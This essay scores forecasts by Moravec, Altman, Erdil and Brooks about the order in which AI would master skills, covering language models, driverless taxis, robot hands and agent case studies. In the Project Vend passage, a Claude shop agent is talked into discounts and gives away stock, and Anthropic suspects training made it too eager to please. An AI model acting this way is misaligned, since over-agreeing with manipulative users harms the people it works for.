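Both machines Moravec predicted arrived early, if we count one floating-point calculation as one operation. In 2003 Virginia Tech passed his original estimate for the brain with a supercomputer assembled from 1,100 Apple desktops for about $5 million. In 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console that could do 12 trillion operations per second. Moravec had by then raised his estimate to 100 trillion, but a $2,000 graphics card reached that figure in 2025, so even the revised forecast looks about right.

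Moravec's forecast of intelligence is harder to score. He gave 2010 as the date for the supercomputer, though an imagined dialogue from MIRI (2021), a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, has him promising strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". He also wrote in the book of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028, but readers disagree about whether he meant intelligent machines or only affordable hardware. Elsewhere in the book he gives machines 50 years to surpass people in every important way, which would make the date 2038.

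Moravec gave a more specific order in *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an interview for Wired magazine. He expected simple robots for basic tasks, then universal robots capable of complex work by 2010, conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. An archive of old predictions at Elon University also records his forecast that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots".

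On that timetable, general-purpose robots would have arrived about 12 years before ChatGPT, but they still have not. Moravec knew very well how hard perception and movement were, but he thought machines would have to master them on the way to everything else. Reasoning from the evolutionary account, he therefore predicted almost the reverse of the modern claim. His successful predictions about hardware do not make up for this error, because the price of computing does not depend on how long ago a skill evolved.

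Gwern reports in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* that in April 2026 a journalist got Moravec to agree to an interview after almost two decades of public silence. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, considers Moravec vindicated but once thought his way of forecasting seemed like numerology. Moravec was 77 and retired, and spent much of his day on an iPad, chatting with ChatGPT about starship designs and nuclear power. According to Huxiu's Chinese retelling, he thought AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer.

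Moravec also admitted to a large mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of purpose-built modules, with engineers writing each ability and deciding which behaviour to allow. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. They seemed to him to imitate a structure that nobody understood, like islanders building a bamboo control tower and expecting aircraft to land. He had not imagined that such networks could suddenly converse as well as a person.

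Engineers who have to write each ability themselves can reasonably expect the most trouble with the abilities that evolution spent longest refining. On the training account, a network learns its abilities from examples, so the order in which they arrive depends much more on which examples exist.

### Forecasts about persuasion and jobs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no date or reason. By 2026 models were changing opinions more than elite debaters did in short typed conversations, so his prediction about persuasion has come true in that setting. Nobody has shown the same for lasting persuasion or for a campaign over several months.

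No one can say whether persuasion came "well before" general intelligence until general intelligence arrives. The leading models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its own staff, but AI has already solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, so the gap could turn out to be short. Altman's forecast was more accurate than Moravec's 1998 forecast, which placed social interaction among the last things machines would master, but Altman had the advantage of having seen ChatGPT in use for almost a year.

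In December 2024, Erdil published a ranking of jobs by the order in which he expected AI to take them over, without giving dates. Its early entries are the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, arts that need no physical skill (novels, music and digital images), and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer. He gave weight to the dexterity a job demands rather than to whether it is done in person, and he thought teachers and pharmacists needed little dexterity even though they usually work face to face.

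Two years later, the predicted order looks right. As Williams reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and METR tentatively credits AI with most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, though they made up only about 0.5% of listening. No robot on the market can do a plumber's job, and surgical robots are mostly instruments that a surgeon steers.

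Erdil deserves less credit for this forecast than he would if he had made it in 2015. A week before he published it, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models in mathematics and programming, so the direction of progress was already visible. His ranking also combines evolutionary age with the supply of training data, and the two factors give the same prediction for nearly every job on his list.

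Evolutionary age and the availability of data lead to different predictions about management. Running a large organisation is a recent skill that people differ in enormously, so Erdil's evolutionary reasoning implies that it should be among the first skills AI takes over. But he warned that the shortage of data would be especially severe there, and he expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs. Software engineering is just as recent, and AI has taken over far more of it. Evolutionary age cannot explain that difference, so his forecast for management relied on the shortage of data.

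### Brooks's dated predictions

The most careful set of forecasts is Rodney Brooks's, which he made on 1 January 2018 and has scored every year since. In most, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. The outcomes in the table come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, except for the count of cities, which comes from Williams.

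| What Brooks was forecasting | Earliest date he gave | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious patterns | 2023 in a laboratory, 2025 in use | Fluent chatbots by 2023; Brooks still considers their memory too weak |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration by July 2026 |
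| A robot that takes a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration by July 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one kind by July 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 11 cities in 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 | Much better suction grippers, slow progress on jointed hands |
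| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |

Almost five years before ChatGPT, Brooks predicted that conversation would arrive before any household robot on the list. This is the best forecast of the order that people now explain with Moravec's paradox. His reasoning was partly Moravec's, since he remarks that what is easy for humans is "still very, very hard for robots". It was also partly commercial, since millions of people already owned a Google or Amazon speaker through which a good conversational program could reach them quickly.

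Most of Brooks's forecasts give only an earliest date, which makes his record look better because they can fail only by being too pessimistic. "Not before 2030" will count as correct even if a useful home robot doesn't appear until 2080. Brooks says he was often too optimistic about how soon things would happen. He also claims success for predicting that the next big thing beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the key idea. He grants that he had no idea it would be language models. Counting them as something beyond deep learning is generous, because they are a form of it.

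Brooks's verdict on conversation, by contrast, is harsh on language models. In January 2024 he objected that ChatGPT had no memory it could update beyond the text of the current exchange. OpenAI has let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025. In January 2026 Brooks still thought that language models would need some form of memory for events, and probably a way to keep learning. That is a higher standard than his 2018 wording suggests.

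Brooks's clearest miss was on driving. He predicted that a taxi service able to go anywhere within part of a city would come no sooner than 2032, two years after his earliest date for dexterous hands. The taxis arrived about eight years before that date, while the hands still haven't arrived. Car companies were too optimistic. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Of these, 18 have fallen due, and by his count none has come true, even late.

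### A rewritten program and a badly run shop

Software agents now do some very large jobs in everyday use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code, and the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

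Rewriting an existing program suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can learn almost everything the new program should do from the old one. It can run both, compare the results and correct any differences, thousands of times if necessary. It has to keep pursuing its goal through many failures, but it does not have to find out what customers want.

An agent running a shop gets much less help. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic, and it lost money. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, the agent let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it paid. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, it replied only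 that it would keep the request in mind.

By December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models had mostly stopped making weekly losses. It credited much of the improvement to better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The agent was still gullible, and was ready to sign a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. The Wall Street Journal ran a version in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, leaving the business with a loss of more than $1,000.

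The rewrite and the shop are the closest real-world comparison between a long job that a program can check and one that it can't. Both are recent kinds of work, and both require an agent to hold a goal and recover from mistakes. The agents did far better where checking was automatic, as the training account predicts. But the shop results are a year old and come from earlier models than the rewrites do, which exaggerates the contrast. Many of the shop's customers were also trying to trick the agent, which few shops face on that scale.

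The gullibility has two plausible explanations. A defender of the evolutionary account could argue that judging whom to trust is an old social skill. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too eager to agree to requests. If that is right, the preference training that makes a model pleasant to talk to also makes it bad at running a shop. The improvement within a year slightly favours Anthropic's explanation, because procedures that slow an agent down can restrain its eagerness to please without improving its judgment of people.

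### Why did driving come before household work?

Driving depends on seeing and anticipating. Animals have done both for hundreds of millions of years, and people have put very little of this skill into text. Yet Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune. Its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June, and in Waymo's own analysis they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

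Under both accounts, driving should have come late, and whether it did depends on the milestone. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT made open-ended conversation publicly available. But Waymo didn't reach its eleventh city until 2026, years after ChatGPT's release.

The evolutionary account can explain why driving took decades, but it has more trouble explaining why self-driving cars got ahead of household robots. Sight is much older than the primate hand, so judging by age alone, driving should have been harder. A defender can fairly answer that a household robot needs more old skills than a car does, because it has to handle things as well as see. But the account then depends on the number of skills as well as their age, and needs a way to count them.

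The comparison must also allow for engineers who avoid an old skill instead of reproducing it. Waymo's cars measure distances with lasers, so they don't have to judge depth from images as people do. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that make other drivers easier to predict. As Brooks points out, a program that drives needs to set only the steering angle, the power and the brakes. A humanoid robot has around 80 joints and can fall over.

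The training account fits better, if its written record can include other kinds of recordings. A car with cameras and sensors captures most of what a human driver sees and everything the driver does, because all of it passes through the steering wheel and two pedals. Hands leave no such record, because a video of someone washing up captures nothing of what their hands feel. According to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026), a human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors.

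The training account also has to allow for data that companies pay to collect. Text was already available on the internet, but Waymo's engineers had to collect recordings of driving over many years, at great expense. A skill with no existing record can still arrive early if a company is willing to pay for one, so a forecaster would have to estimate what the recordings will cost and who will pay for them. Nobody seems to have done this for driving in 2018. The training account therefore explains the order in which cars and hands arrived better than its rival does, but it can't be credited with predicting that order.

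Waymo also pays people to do what its cars can't. Brooks lists three groups: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

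An empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past a lorry outside Brooks's house, where a nine-foot load was sticking out from the tail lift. Brooks stood in its way three times before it turned round, and he suspects that a remote worker had intervened. A human driver would have understood that the lorry was going to leave uphill. This is one anecdote, and the crash figures are much better evidence of how the cars do on average. But the car could see and steer, which suggests that the remaining weakness is in working out what the people around it are doing.

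### Ability, cost, law and trust

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasters go badly wrong when they confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment. The same confusion can mislead anyone who uses deployed systems as evidence about ability.

California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after several cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in these incidents. The company, which had already taken its cars off freeways in May, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The incidents are evidence about ability, because the cars misread situations that a human driver would normally understand. The ban also reflects how much risk the state will accept, since a regulator can keep a car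 off the road for a few alarming errors even if it injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

The number of cities Waymo serves reflects cost more than driving ability. Waymo could expand from 11 cities to 50 without its cars getting any better at interpreting construction sites. Each new city needs cars, depots, local testing and permits, and paying remote staff offsets part of the saving from having no driver. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money.

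A lack of public trust could also hold the cars back. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to hours of traffic jams across the north of San Francisco as people went to watch the fireworks. Brooks wonders whether residents might eventually demand that the city shut such services down. He also wonders how the cars would cope after an earthquake, when the phone network may fail and support workers have their own families to look after.

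Language models face far lower barriers to public release. A developer can offer a new model to everyone with a phone on the day it is ready, and a poor answer usually harms nobody. ChatGPT could spread while it still made mistakes that would have shut down a taxi service. The order in which products reached the public therefore exaggerates the lead of talking over physical work. Part of that lead exists because copying software is faster than building machines.

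This effect can be large for robots. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoid robots in 10% of US households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. If American homes had 10,000 at the end of 2026, the total would have to grow about sixfold every year for four years. Brooks was astonished by the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, the number of robots would reach about 36,000 by the end of 2030, however good they were.

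But cost is not yet the main obstacle for household robots. Newman wrote in September 2026 that AI for physical work was still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, with no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people could try. He warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Brooks says that when humanoid robots handle objects in front of a live audience, a person is operating them remotely. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks that are still hard for AI-powered robots.

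Specialised robots, by contrast, are already in wide use. Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and he says his present company's robots work in warehouses across North America without remote operators. Moravec told his interviewer that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s. All of these robots roll across floors and, like driverless cars, avoid most contact with the things around them.

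Robots still need better hands for physical work that involves contact. Some robot hands now have as many joints as a human hand, and some fingertips contain thousands of touch sensors, but Newman knows of no hand in which such tiny sensors survive heavy use. Brooks argued in 2025 that companies were collecting the wrong data for teaching dexterity, and he predicts that robots on the market will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Under the training account, his prediction could prove wrong if someone builds a durable sense of touch and records enough work done with it. The evolutionary account gives no comparable way to predict when the hands will improve.
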